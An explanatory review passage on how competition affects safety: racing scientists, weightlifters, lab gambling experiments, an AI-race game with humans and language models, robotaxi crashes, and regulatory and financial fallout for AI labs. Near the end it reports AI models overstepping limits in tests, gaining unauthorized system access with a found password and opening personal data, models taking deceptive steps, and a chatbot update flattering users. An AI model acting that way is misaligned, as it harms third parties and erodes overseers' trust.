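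None of these studies shows that followers gambled more, because a firm can innovate often by making small, nearly certain improvements. To measure gambling, a researcher would need to know how widely the results of each firm's projects varied, including failed ones. The disk-drive studies measure how often firms innovated, which is closer to the effort in theoretical patent races. They also provide little evidence about danger, since a follower that innovates may only be catching up with what the leader already sells.

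### When to stop improving and publish

Scientists also race for credit for discoveries. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, model two scientists who may be working on the same problem in secret. Once a scientist starts a project, they must decide how long to improve it before publishing. More time always raises quality, but each month adds less than the one before, and a rival may publish first. The second to publish gets some credit, but less than the first.

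Neither scientist can see the other's progress. Each believes that a rival, if there is one, is equally likely to have started at any time within a certain period before or after. It follows from these assumptions that a scientist should stop when

percentage gain in quality from another month = cost of a month's delay + percentage loss of expected credit.

The last term depends on how likely the scientist is to have a rival, how close together rivals start, and how much less credit goes to whoever publishes second. If any of these increases, the scientist publishes sooner and the work is worse.

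This rule does not depend on the project's importance, because importance raises the gain from better work and the loss from coming second in the same proportion. Importance matters earlier, when scientists decide how much to invest in starting a project. They invest more in an important project, so it is more likely to have a rival, and both scientists then hurry. Hill and Stein therefore predict that scientists will do their worst work on the most important problems.

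Suppose a project can never be perfect, but each month of work removes 18 percent of its remaining faults. Credit loses 1 percent of its value with each month of delay. A scientist who knows there is no rival should work for about 15 months and reach 95 percent of the best possible quality. Now suppose the scientist knows there is a rival, who may have started up to six months earlier or later, and second place earns nothing. Working another month then raises the chance of losing from 50 percent to about 58 percent, which by itself reduces the expected credit by a sixth. Both scientists stop after less than four months, at 53 percent of the best possible quality.

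### Measuring haste in protein research

Hill and Stein tested these predictions in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A team grows crystals of a protein, fires X-rays at them, and builds a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern. The team can improve the result by growing better crystals or refining the model for longer. Most journals require teams to deposit their finished structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that keeps them hidden until publication.

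The archive allowed Hill and Stein to measure each part of the model for 20,434 newly solved proteins:

- For a project's potential, they predicted how highly it would rank in citations, using only facts known in advance, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it.
- For competition, they looked for cases in which two teams had solved nearly identical proteins and the losing team had already deposited its structure when the winner's became public.
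- For speed, they counted the time between the X-ray experiment and the deposit.
- For quality, they combined three technical scores for how detailed and accurate a structure is. The archive calculates or checks these scores itself, so authors cannot inflate them.

They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. About 6 percent of the low-potential projects were in a race, and the share was nearly 4 percentage points higher for the high-potential ones. Scientists finished the high-potential projects sooner, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a structure from the 50th percentile to about the 24th.

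### Was competition the cause?

Because important proteins might be harder to solve, Hill and Stein controlled for each protein's size, which strongly predicts quality. The estimated effect on quality shrank by only about 10 percent. They also compared projects led by the same scientist, in case careless people tend to choose important problems, and about three-quarters of the effect remained.

The main test uses structural-genomics groups, which had less reason to race. These publicly funded teams aim to solve a wide variety of protein structures and share the results. They publish papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other scientists. If important proteins are harder to solve, they should be harder for these groups too, so any additional drop in quality on those proteins among other scientists is probably due to competition.

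The table shows the difference between high-potential and low-potential projects in each comparison, calculated from Hill and Stein's estimates.

| Comparison | High-potential projects finished sooner by | Quality lower by |
|---|---|---|
| All scientists outside structural genomics | 2.4 months | 0.7 standard deviations |
| Projects with the same lead scientist | 1.5 months (not statistically significant) | 0.5 standard deviations |
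| Difference relative to structural-genomics groups | 4.3 months | 0.4 standard deviations |

The two kinds of scientist did work of similar quality on unimportant proteins, but the gap in quality grew with the proteins' potential. Structural-genomics groups also did somewhat worse work on important proteins, by about 0.26 standard deviations, either because these proteins are harder to work on or because the groups care a little about being first. Hill and Stein therefore regard 0.4 standard deviations as a conservative estimate of the effect of competition.

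The evidence on speed is weaker than the evidence on quality. The archive does not record the time spent growing crystals, which is often the longest step. Structural-genomics groups also deposited their structures more than a year sooner on average, largely because they seldom wrote a paper, and the quality of their work did not suffer. A short interval between experiment and deposit therefore does not always mean that the work was rushed.

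Structures that ended up in a recorded race were only 0.02 standard deviations worse than the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. This does not rule out an effect of competition, because scientists in a secretive field have to respond to the rivals they fear, whether or not those rivals exist. Hill and Stein therefore looked for something that would make a rival more likely without making the work harder. They used human proteins, which attract more interest than similar proteins from other species because of their medical uses. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and a difference of that size went with work that took about two months less and was 0.2 standard deviations worse. The comparison is valid only if competition is the sole reason for the lower quality of human structures. Human proteins were slightly simpler than others on average,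 so complexity is unlikely to explain the result.

In an experiment, Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Some read that a rival was almost certainly working on the same problem, and others that a rival was very unlikely. The first group expected to finish in 11 months and the second in 17. The first group also scored 3.4 percent lower on an index of the checks they planned to make before submitting the paper, and 5 to 10 percent lower on repeating key experiments and running additional ones.

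These cuts are small compared with the time saved. Scientists who fear a rival may speed up mostly by working longer hours or putting other projects aside, and only partly by dropping checks. But the answers describe intentions, and respondents may have been reluctant to admit carelessness. A wider survey of 8,237 researchers found similar results in most of the other fields it covered, though fewer than one in ten of those contacted completed it.

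### What losing the race costs

The value of second place matters in this model, as it did for shortcuts and accidents. In *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein measured it using 1,611 races in the same archive. In each race, the losing team had finished its structure but not yet made it public when the winner's appeared. The teams' experience and prestige were poor predictors of who won, so the result of the race probably explains most of the difference in how their papers fared afterward.

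The losers were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, but their papers were 20 percent less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals and received 21 percent fewer citations. A losing paper therefore got 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations, whereas many theoretical models assume that it gets nothing.

Losing also had some lasting effects. The losers' later work received 17 percent fewer citations, and 32 percent fewer for scientists early in their careers. Teams that lost before finishing their structure often changed the project, for instance by adding more structures or analyzing what the protein does. They took 1.3 years longer to deposit their work than teams that had already finished when they lost.

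Reputation affects how the credit is split. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 66 percent of the citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 47 percent, less than the laboratory it beat. If reputation affects customers or investors in the same way, a famous AI lab loses less by finishing second than an unknown one does.

Scientists greatly overestimated both their chance of being beaten to publication and the citations they would lose. Hill and Stein asked 915 structural biologists about being beaten between submitting a paper and publishing it. On average, the biologists put the chance at 25 percent, compared with about 3 percent implied by the archive, and expected to lose 59 percent of the citations rather than 21 percent. The next table shows how much such a mistake could matter in the invented project if a rival is certain to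 exist.

| Credit for second place, as a share of the winner's | Time before publishing | Share of the best possible quality |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8 months | 53% |
| 41%, as scientists expected | 6.3 months | 71% |
| 79%, as measured | 10.2 months | 87% |

Scientists who overestimated how much they would lose by finishing second would publish about four months too early by their own standards. An AI lab could make the same mistake and cut its testing more than its own interests justified.

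### Who pays for the haste

A rough structure may be good enough to show what a protein does, but designing a drug around it takes more precision. Among structures from outside structural genomics, about 35 percent fall short of a suggested standard of detail for drug design, and about 45 percent fall short of a similar standard for accuracy. Hill and Stein found that structures that fell short of these standards, or nearly did, were the targets of fewer drugs. This correlation suggests, but doesn't prove, that the losses in quality are large enough to matter outside the field.

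Other teams eventually recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality, which Hill and Stein measured by replacing each original structure with the best later version. But the first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and the improving team usually had to start again with new crystals. If one team rushes a project in six months and a second team then takes 12 months to do it carefully, the result takes 18 months of work instead of the 12 that a single careful project would have needed.

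Hill and Stein estimate that this duplicated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. The lower figure is based on 18,963 repeat structures that fully made up the lost quality, at $80,000 each. The higher figure is based on all 54,816 repeats, at $160,000 each, although many did not improve on the original. The lower figure is therefore easier to defend as a cost of racing. It may still be too high if the first structure made the second one cheaper to produce, but neither figure includes the cost of delayed research. Hill and Stein do not conclude that science has too much competition, since racing also encourages effort and early publication.

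Structural biologists once had a custom that prevented much of this waste. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams usually let it work out the structure alone. Teams could still race to grow the crystals, an uncertain step that was more likely to succeed if several teams tried it. The winner could then take its time working out the structure, where care mattered most. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained.

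Publishing early in this field is a shortcut rather than a gamble, because the time saved is certain. *Race to the Bottom* is therefore closer to the worry about AI labs than the disk-drive studies are, and it supports the view that people cut precautions when they fear a rival will finish first. *Scooped!* measures the size of the prize, which determines how strong the pressure to cut precautions is.

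Neither paper tests what happens when a shortcut could remove a competitor from the race. A scientist who publishes a poor structure still gets the credit for being first, and later researchers do much of the work of improving it. Haste can cause more serious errors in other fields. Hill and Stein mention AstraZeneca's trial of a COVID-19 vaccine, in which the company accidentally gave some volunteers half doses, probably because of extreme time pressure. Scientists said the error made them less confident in the results, and correcting it would have required a new trial.

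None of these races involves the shared hazard, since no disk drive or protein structure could destroy the prize for everyone. Another team can redo a bad protein structure for roughly $120,000. The studies therefore cannot show whether rivals would be more careful if a mistake could not be repaired.

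## How do people behave in contests and in laboratory races?

The disk-drive studies could not measure risk-taking, because companies seldom reveal how risky they expect a project to be. Weightlifters reveal this when they publicly announce a weight before each attempt. A heavier weight brings a better score if the lift succeeds but makes failure more likely. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, used these announcements to separate the risk athletes chose from how well they then performed.

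### Weightlifters and their rank

Genakos and Pagliero's data cover 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympic Games and the world and European championships from 1990 to 2006. Each lifter has three attempts at each of two kinds of lift, and the best successful attempt of each kind counts. A lifter's best and worst ranks during a competition are about six places apart on average, so Genakos and Pagliero could compare the same person's choices in different positions.

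Lifters who were behind took more risk than leaders, unless they were far behind. The announced weight rose by 1.8 kilograms from first place to sixth, half the average increase between one attempt and the next. It fell again further down the ranking, and lifters below 17th place took about as much risk as the leaders.

This may be because a gamble raises the chance of winning less for a very distant follower than for one moderately far behind, as the simple formula for that chance shows. If a gamble also has a downside, such as wasting one of three attempts, it may be worthwhile only for the closer follower. This could also help explain why the fund managers furthest behind cut their risk, though they also had to consider their job security.

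Leaders also performed worse. An athlete was at least 10 percent more likely to lift the announced weight when ranked sixth than when ranked first, after accounting for how heavy it was. Genakos and Pagliero think pressure is the most likely reason, because athletes also failed more often in closer and more prestigious competitions. A leader may therefore choose the safer option and still make more mistakes.

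Not all sports show the same pattern. *Leading effect risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* tested the predictions that leading professional teams try harder after an early success and sabotage their rivals, and that trailing teams take more risk in the final stage. The data supported none of these predictions, although the teams had clear incentives. Risk is harder to observe in a team contest than in a lifter's announced weight, which may explain some of the difference.

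### What a public leaderboard does

A weightlifter who falls behind has only a few attempts left and little reason to quit, but a player who falls behind in an online research contest can stop working. The company Kaggle hosts contests in which players submit predictions and see everyone's scores on a public leaderboard. Lemus and Marshall (2020) point out in *Dynamic Tournament Design* that a leaderboard could lead some players to quit and others to keep working.

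Suppose the prize is worth 100 and another week of work costs a player 10. Without a leaderboard, the player guesses that the week would raise the chance of winning by 15 percentage points, and keeps working. If the leaderboard shows a distant leader, the true gain may be only 5 points, and the player should quit. If it shows a near tie, the gain may be 30 points, and the player has more reason to work than before.

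In the earlier version of their paper (2018), Lemus and Marshall estimated a model of players' choices from 55 Kaggle contests, then used it to predict what would happen under different rules about what players could see, how the organizer divided the prize, and who could enter. Changing what players could see had the largest predicted effect.

Organizers can also keep players interested by changing the prizes. Most contests pay only for the final ranking, so a player with no hope of a high finish has no reason to keep trying. Lemus and Marshall (2023), in *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, proposed prizes that depend on what happens during the contest. Both their model and a randomized trial indicated that such prizes can significantly improve the results.

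This research measures effort and exit, not how much risk players take. It suggests that a lab might leave the race, rather than gamble or play safe, if it learns it is far behind.

### Gambling with and without a rival

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely remove the contest to see whether the risk-taking disappears too. Embrey, Seel and Reiss did this in a laboratory with 240 students (*Gambling in risk-taking contests*, 2024). Each student watched a number on a screen that started at 15 and moved up or down by one every quarter second. The student could stop it at any time within 90 seconds, and it stopped by itself at zero. In the contest, two students played without seeing each other's number, and the one with the higher final number won €1.50.

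Downward moves were always more likely than upward ones, so continuing lowered the number on average. According to Seel and Strack's theory, contestants should gamble anyway, because a rival can easily beat anyone who stops at a predictable number.

The same students also played alone, with each point of their final number worth a 1-in-30 chance of winning the same prize. A student who stopped immediately had a 50% chance of winning, and continuing could only lower it. The table shows the results for the last five rounds of each task.

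| Chance of each upward move | Kept going against a rival | Kept going alone | Average final number against a rival | Average final number alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.6% | 96% | 95% | 14.7 | 14.2 |
| 47% | 82% | 79% | 12.9 | 12.7 |
| 34% | 26% | 36% | 14.7 | 14.4 |

The contest results fit the theory well. Students gambled at all three levels, and they lost most when the odds were moderately bad. But they gambled almost as much when they had no opponent, so the contest results alone would have overstated the effect of competition. Embrey and colleagues suggest that some students enjoyed gambling, and note that a wish simply to do something would produce the same data.

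Competition did have some effects. At moderately bad odds, students were more likely to gamble if their previous opponent had finished above 15, and less likely if that opponent had stopped at 15. Students who played the contest first also gambled less often when they later played alone. At the worst odds, a rival may have discouraged gambling, though this depended on which task came first.

Other experiments have found that a player's position affects how much risk they take. As Embrey and colleagues recount, Petra Nieken and Dirk Sliwka gave one contestant a head start and found that the contestant who was behind tended to choose the higher risk. Dijk, Holmén and Kirchler had students manage investments over several periods. Those behind chose assets with a small chance of a large gain, and those ahead chose assets with a small chance of a large loss. In a similar experiment by Kirchler,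 Lindner and Weitzel, finance professionals took more risk when they could see a ranking, even if it did not affect their pay. Students did so only when the ranking determined their pay.

### More contestants and visible winners

In Eriksen and Kvaløy's tournaments, taking risk could only lower a student's chance of winning. Each of 192 students started every round with 100 units and could bet any part of them on a lottery. The lottery paid back four times the bet one time in five, and otherwise the student lost the bet. The student with the most units at the end of the round won a cash prize.

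Suppose three of four contestants bet and the fourth does not. All three lose 51 percent of the time, and the fourth then wins the round. The three who bet share the other 49 percent of wins, or about 16 percent each. Betting nothing is therefore the best strategy, but many students bet anyway.

| Contestants | Feedback on the winner's total | Average bet | Share of bets that were zero |
|---|---|---|---|
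| 2 | No | 17.8 | 63% |
| 4 | No | 36.7 | 28% |
| 4 | Yes | 50.5 | 20% |

In a fourth version, with four contestants and feedback, the lottery paid ten times the bet instead of four times. The average bet was almost the same, at 52.1, so the students were probably not just trying to collect as many units as possible.

In the first round, students in the two-player game bet significantly less than those in the four-player games with feedback. But neither the extra contestants nor the feedback made a statistically significant difference on its own until later in the game. The delay in the effect of feedback is what one would expect if students learned from the winners they saw. When all four contestants bet, at least one wins the lottery 59 percent of the time, so students who get feedback usually see a gamble that paid off. The higher the winner's total in one round, the more the others bet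 in the next.

Students could also learn from feedback that the best strategy was to bet nothing. Those who saw someone win with exactly 100 units, and therefore without betting, were more likely to bet nothing themselves. But among students who had feedback and the fourfold lottery, those who never found the best strategy raised their average bet from 67 in the first five rounds to 81 in the last five.

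These are all gambles, and the worst result was to lose a small prize. The next experiment gave players a shortcut instead.

### An AI race for two players

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and asked them to imagine running companies in a technological race. Their main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 moves. In each round, both players chose either a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of one and a half steps, then saw each other's choice. The race lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

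An unsafe move also earned more in the round it was played. If both players moved safely, each received 1 unit, and if both moved unsafely, each received 2. If only one moved unsafely, that player received 2.4 and the other 0.6. An unsafe move therefore earned 1.4 units more than a safe one, whatever the rival did.

At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had moved unsafely in half the rounds faced a 30 percent chance of a setback.

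The next table shows what a player could expect to earn by making the same move throughout, calculated from Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas.

| Player's moves | Rival's moves | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

With a maximum of 10 percent, unsafe play earns more whatever the rival does. With the higher maximums, a player who must make the same move throughout does best by matching the rival. Both playing safe and both playing unsafe are then equilibria, but both players earn far more when they play safe.

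### Why coming second was safe

A player who lost the race never faced the setback draw, however recklessly they had played, so the two players had very different incentives. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, each unsafe move added 10 percentage points to the winner's chance of losing more than 100 units. A player who was certain to lose gained 1.4 units from the same move without adding any risk.

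A player could do better by losing on purpose. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always unsafe, a player who makes one safe move and is unsafe from then on finishes half a step behind, avoids the risk draw and keeps 16.6 units. A player who is unsafe from the start ties with the rival. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, the tie is worth only about 7 units, so coming second is better. At 60 percent, the tie is worth 27 units, so tying is better.

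The rules therefore gave followers a reason to be unsafe that was unrelated to catching up. A real lab in second place lacks this protection, since a serious accident could ruin it whether or not it was winning. An experiment in which every player faced the draw would be a fairer test of whether falling behind makes people careless.

### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data: that players would be safer when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people who were more tolerant of risk would play differently. Neither prediction held. After the first round, about 56 percent of moves in both groups were unsafe.

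The earnings table makes the first of these failures less surprising, because the best reply to a rival who never changes moves is the same at both levels. Only players who saw the advantage of finishing just behind would have had a reason to act differently.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results. Its members made 64 percent of their moves unsafely, significantly more than the other groups, but the difference was no longer significant after controlling for age, sex, nationality and risk tolerance. In the 10 percent group, 69 percent of members came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that a higher private accident cost makes people more careful.

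The rival's last move predicted behavior better. In the main analysis, if a player had just moved safely and had an even chance of moving unsafely next, an unsafe move by the rival raised that chance to about 65 percent. In the registered analysis, which allowed some pairs to be generally less safe than others, the chance rose to only 57 percent, and the effect narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Part of the apparent copying may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

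The evidence on position is weaker still, despite the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. When Fernández Domingos and Han entered position and past moves as separate factors, players who were ahead seemed slightly more likely to be unsafe. When they let the factors interact, players who were ahead tended to play more safely, but only if both players had just moved safely, and this result was significant only in the version that also accounted for each player's first move.

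The confusion arises partly because unsafe moves put a player ahead. People inclined to be unsafe will therefore often be leading, which can hide any caution that a lead produces. An experimenter could separate the effect of a lead from players' own inclinations by giving randomly chosen players a head start, as Nieken and Sliwka did.

Every player also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play came from competition. The extra 1.4 units would have given players a reason to play unsafely without a rival too. The students in Embrey and colleagues' experiment took risks even when they were alone and could only lose by doing so.

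### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. The table compares the language models' unsafe moves with those of the human players and with the prediction of a theoretical model, similar to that of Han and colleagues, in which players copy whatever strategy earns more.

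| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Theoretical model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

People responded far less to the risk than the theory predicts. The three language models from Google played more safely as the risk rose, and the two from OpenAI hardly responded. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 responded most strongly. Almost all its moves were unsafe at the lowest risk, and almost none were at the highest.

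GPT-5.4 nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but its moves depended little on its opponent's. Pham and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict each player's next move from the state of the race. The opponent's last move supplied 48 percent of the predictive weight for people, but only 7 percent for GPT-5.4 nano. People's opening moves also varied much more than Claude Opus 5's. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds into 11 common patterns. Human games included all 11, while every Claude Opus 5 game fell into just two.

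It is unclear whether the language models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly for only one model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of questions about how a move would change the state of the race and 17 percent of questions about expected earnings. When the researchers showed it the immediate consequences of each move, its share of unsafe moves rose from 52 to 61 percent, although the game had not changed.

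Instructions had an even larger effect. Telling a model that it was playing a risk-seeking executive instead of a very cautious one raised its share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points. In people, measured risk tolerance was almost unrelated to unsafe play. But the two results are not really comparable, because the models were following a description in the prompt, while the people were answering a question about their own preferences.

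The study can therefore show only how particular models respond to a particular description of a race, not what the managers of an AI lab would do. The models are a poor substitute for human participants.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. Without a character to play, GPT-5 nano was unsafe in 20 percent of its moves when leading and 33 percent when last, which fits the theory of leads. But when it played a risk-seeking executive, it was unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). Pham and colleagues suspect the same problem as in the human data, that players who are often unsafe tend to become leaders. GPT-5.4 nano was unsafe about 85 percent of the time in every position. Adding more players did not steadily raise or lower unsafe play in either model. The payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players,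 so these races cannot isolate the effect of an extra rival.

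## What does an accident cost a company that is racing?

Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's game knew the odds of a setback and exactly what they would lose, but a company has to guess both. Driverless taxis offer some of the best evidence, because two companies had serious accidents while still years from a profitable service, and both later left the race.

### Uber and Cruise

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Uber immediately stopped its road tests everywhere, and eight days later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. Uber let its California permit lapse, closed its Arizona operation in May and laid off about 300 people there. It resumed limited tests in Pittsburgh in December.

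Investors were slower than regulators to withdraw their support. In April 2019, Toyota, the parts maker Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $1 billion in Uber's driverless unit, at a valuation of $7.25 billion. In December 2020, Uber announced that it would hand the unit to a competitor, Aurora, in a deal that valued the unit at about $4 billion, and would invest $400 million in Aurora. The pandemic had cut Uber's ride business that year and the company was trying to become profitable, so the crash only partly explains the deal.

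Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors, declined faster. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate driverless cars, and two days later Cruise halted driverless service nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November. In December it dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

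Fines were a tiny part of the accident's cost to Cruise. The company paid $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency, $500,000 in a settlement with federal prosecutors and $112,500 to California's utilities commission, or about $2.1 million in all. Losing its permits did far more damage, because the company kept spending while its service was suspended.

### The accident or the handling?

All three of Cruise's fines were for false or incomplete reporting, not for the collision itself. The Department of Motor Vehicles said it suspended Cruise because its cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had first shown officials a video that ended before the dragging, which Cruise disputed. A law firm hired by Cruise found that employees had tried to play the full video in several meetings, sometimes over a bad connection, but had not pointed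 out the dragging.

Cruise's handling of the accident probably ended its chance of surviving the setback. But the car had also failed badly. Its software did not recognize that a person was underneath, and Cruise had to recall 950 vehicles to fix the fault. Cruise already had little goodwill. In August the same department had asked it to halve its San Francisco fleet after a collision with a fire truck.

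Uber's case suggests the opposite. Arizona suspended Uber's testing within days because of the death itself, long before investigators established what went wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board later blamed the distracted driver and Uber's weak safety management. Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one, and its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

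Companies also left this race without any such accident. Argo AI, backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in October 2022 when its owners decided a profitable service was too far away. An accident may therefore do the most harm to a company whose backers already have doubts.

### What happened to their rivals

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a small taxi service near Phoenix nine months after the Tempe crash. It expanded slowly, city by city, and by April 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week.

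Waymo had accidents too. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica at low speed, causing minor injuries. Waymo contacted the federal safety agency the same day. The agency opened an investigation, but Waymo kept operating and announced $16 billion in new funding less than two weeks later. Prompt reporting may have helped, although the injuries were also much less serious than in the other two cases.

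One company's accident can hurt its rivals at first by shrinking the market for everyone, and still leave the survivors better off. After the Tempe crash, Toyota and Nvidia paused their own road tests. The American motoring association AAA found that 73 percent of US drivers in April 2018 would be afraid to ride in a fully driverless car, up from 63 percent in late 2017. After the Cruise accident, California let Waymo keep operating, and Waymo soon had San Francisco's driverless taxi market largely to itself.

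### When a chatbot fails in public

Failures of released AI models have so far harmed their makers much less. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it so agreeable that it endorsed users' harmful ideas. Some testers had felt that something was off, but early users had rated the update well. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. They also alleged that the company had squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into a week to launch it a day before a Google event. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. Meanwhile, ChatGPT's weekly users roughly doubled, from 400 million in February to 800 million in October, and investors raised their valuation of the company from $300 billion to $500 billion. Growth might have been faster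 without the failures, but any loss was too small to show up in these figures.

The legal consequences took longer. On October 14, 2026, almost 18 months after the faulty update, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*).

Elon Musk's company xAI had two public failures. In July 2025, its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in posts on the social network X. Six days later, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Around New Year 2026, users prompted Grok to produce sexualized images of real people without their consent. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and British and European regulators opened investigations. During the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised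 $20 billion.

Anthropic lost government business without having an accident. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models after the company refused to allow some military and surveillance uses. Fortune (2026) reported that the defense department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models by June. If a customer leaves over a policy dispute but stays with a supplier whose product has just failed, labs have little reason to be careful.

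These cases are a biased sample, because all the companies were growing fast and had eager investors. The fund managers in Kempf and colleagues' study also had less to fear when money was plentiful. A similar failure in a downturn might cost a lab its next round of funding.

### Regulators and courts

The incidents that brought federal investigators to the labs mostly involved unreleased models. Curi describes several such models that hacked websites or took deceptive or aggressive steps during tests. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four Anthropic models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued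 goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, started its inquiry in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The inquiry became public on September 30. Technology leaders had signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House the day before, according to Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026).

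On October 14, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On October 26, the day Anthropic began presenting its share sale to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic told those investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

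A fine alone would probably not hurt much. The FTC's best-known penalty against a technology company is the $5 billion Facebook agreed to pay in 2019 for breaking an earlier privacy order. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $17.0 billion, so a fine of that size would equal about 27 days of its revenue. A forced redesign could hurt more, because it would also take time. The FTC's authority covers unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, which fits misleading safety claims better than a disaster that harms people who never used the product.

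A November 2026 lawsuit seeks to halt all frontier development. A court order stopping every leading lab would slow the race, but because it would stop the careful labs too, the prospect of it gives no lab a reason to take more care than its rivals. Plaintiffs in such a case could also quote the companies' warnings about AI. If courts accepted these as evidence, executives would have a reason to say less about the dangers.

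### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that sells shares to the public must describe the risks it faces, so its filing is a rare statement of which penalties it expects. By Mills's count, Anthropic used 69,800 words to describe its risks in October 2026, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Such lists protect a company against later lawsuits, and a long one does not show that managers act on the risks it describes.

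Anthropic's safety warnings go well beyond the usual ones. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports the company's admission that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have already got around some of them. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to pay for a catastrophic AI incident. The company also expects "significant reputational harm" from its dispute with the defense department, however the court case ends, and says that customers may delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

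Anthropic's computing contracts could make any loss of customers much more serious. Rijo puts these commitments at $895.4 billion. Mills explains that some require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their use fairly quickly. If Anthropic missed certain payments, it could default on other agreements and lose its access to computing power.

If an accident reduced Anthropic's revenue by 10 percent and none of its costs fell, its operating loss would rise from about $0.6 billion a quarter to $2.3 billion. The company could absorb that for a long time, because it has $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). But its payments for computing power will grow, and a company that has planned for rapid growth could be in trouble if an accident merely stopped it from growing.

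Customers can react quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45 percent in the third quarter, slower than before, and Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to the quality of its models compared with its rivals'. The security incidents drew wide attention only in late September, too late to explain the slowdown. So a lab that falls behind can see its revenue growth slow within months, even if it never has an accident. This discourages caution, because extra testing can make a lab fall behind.

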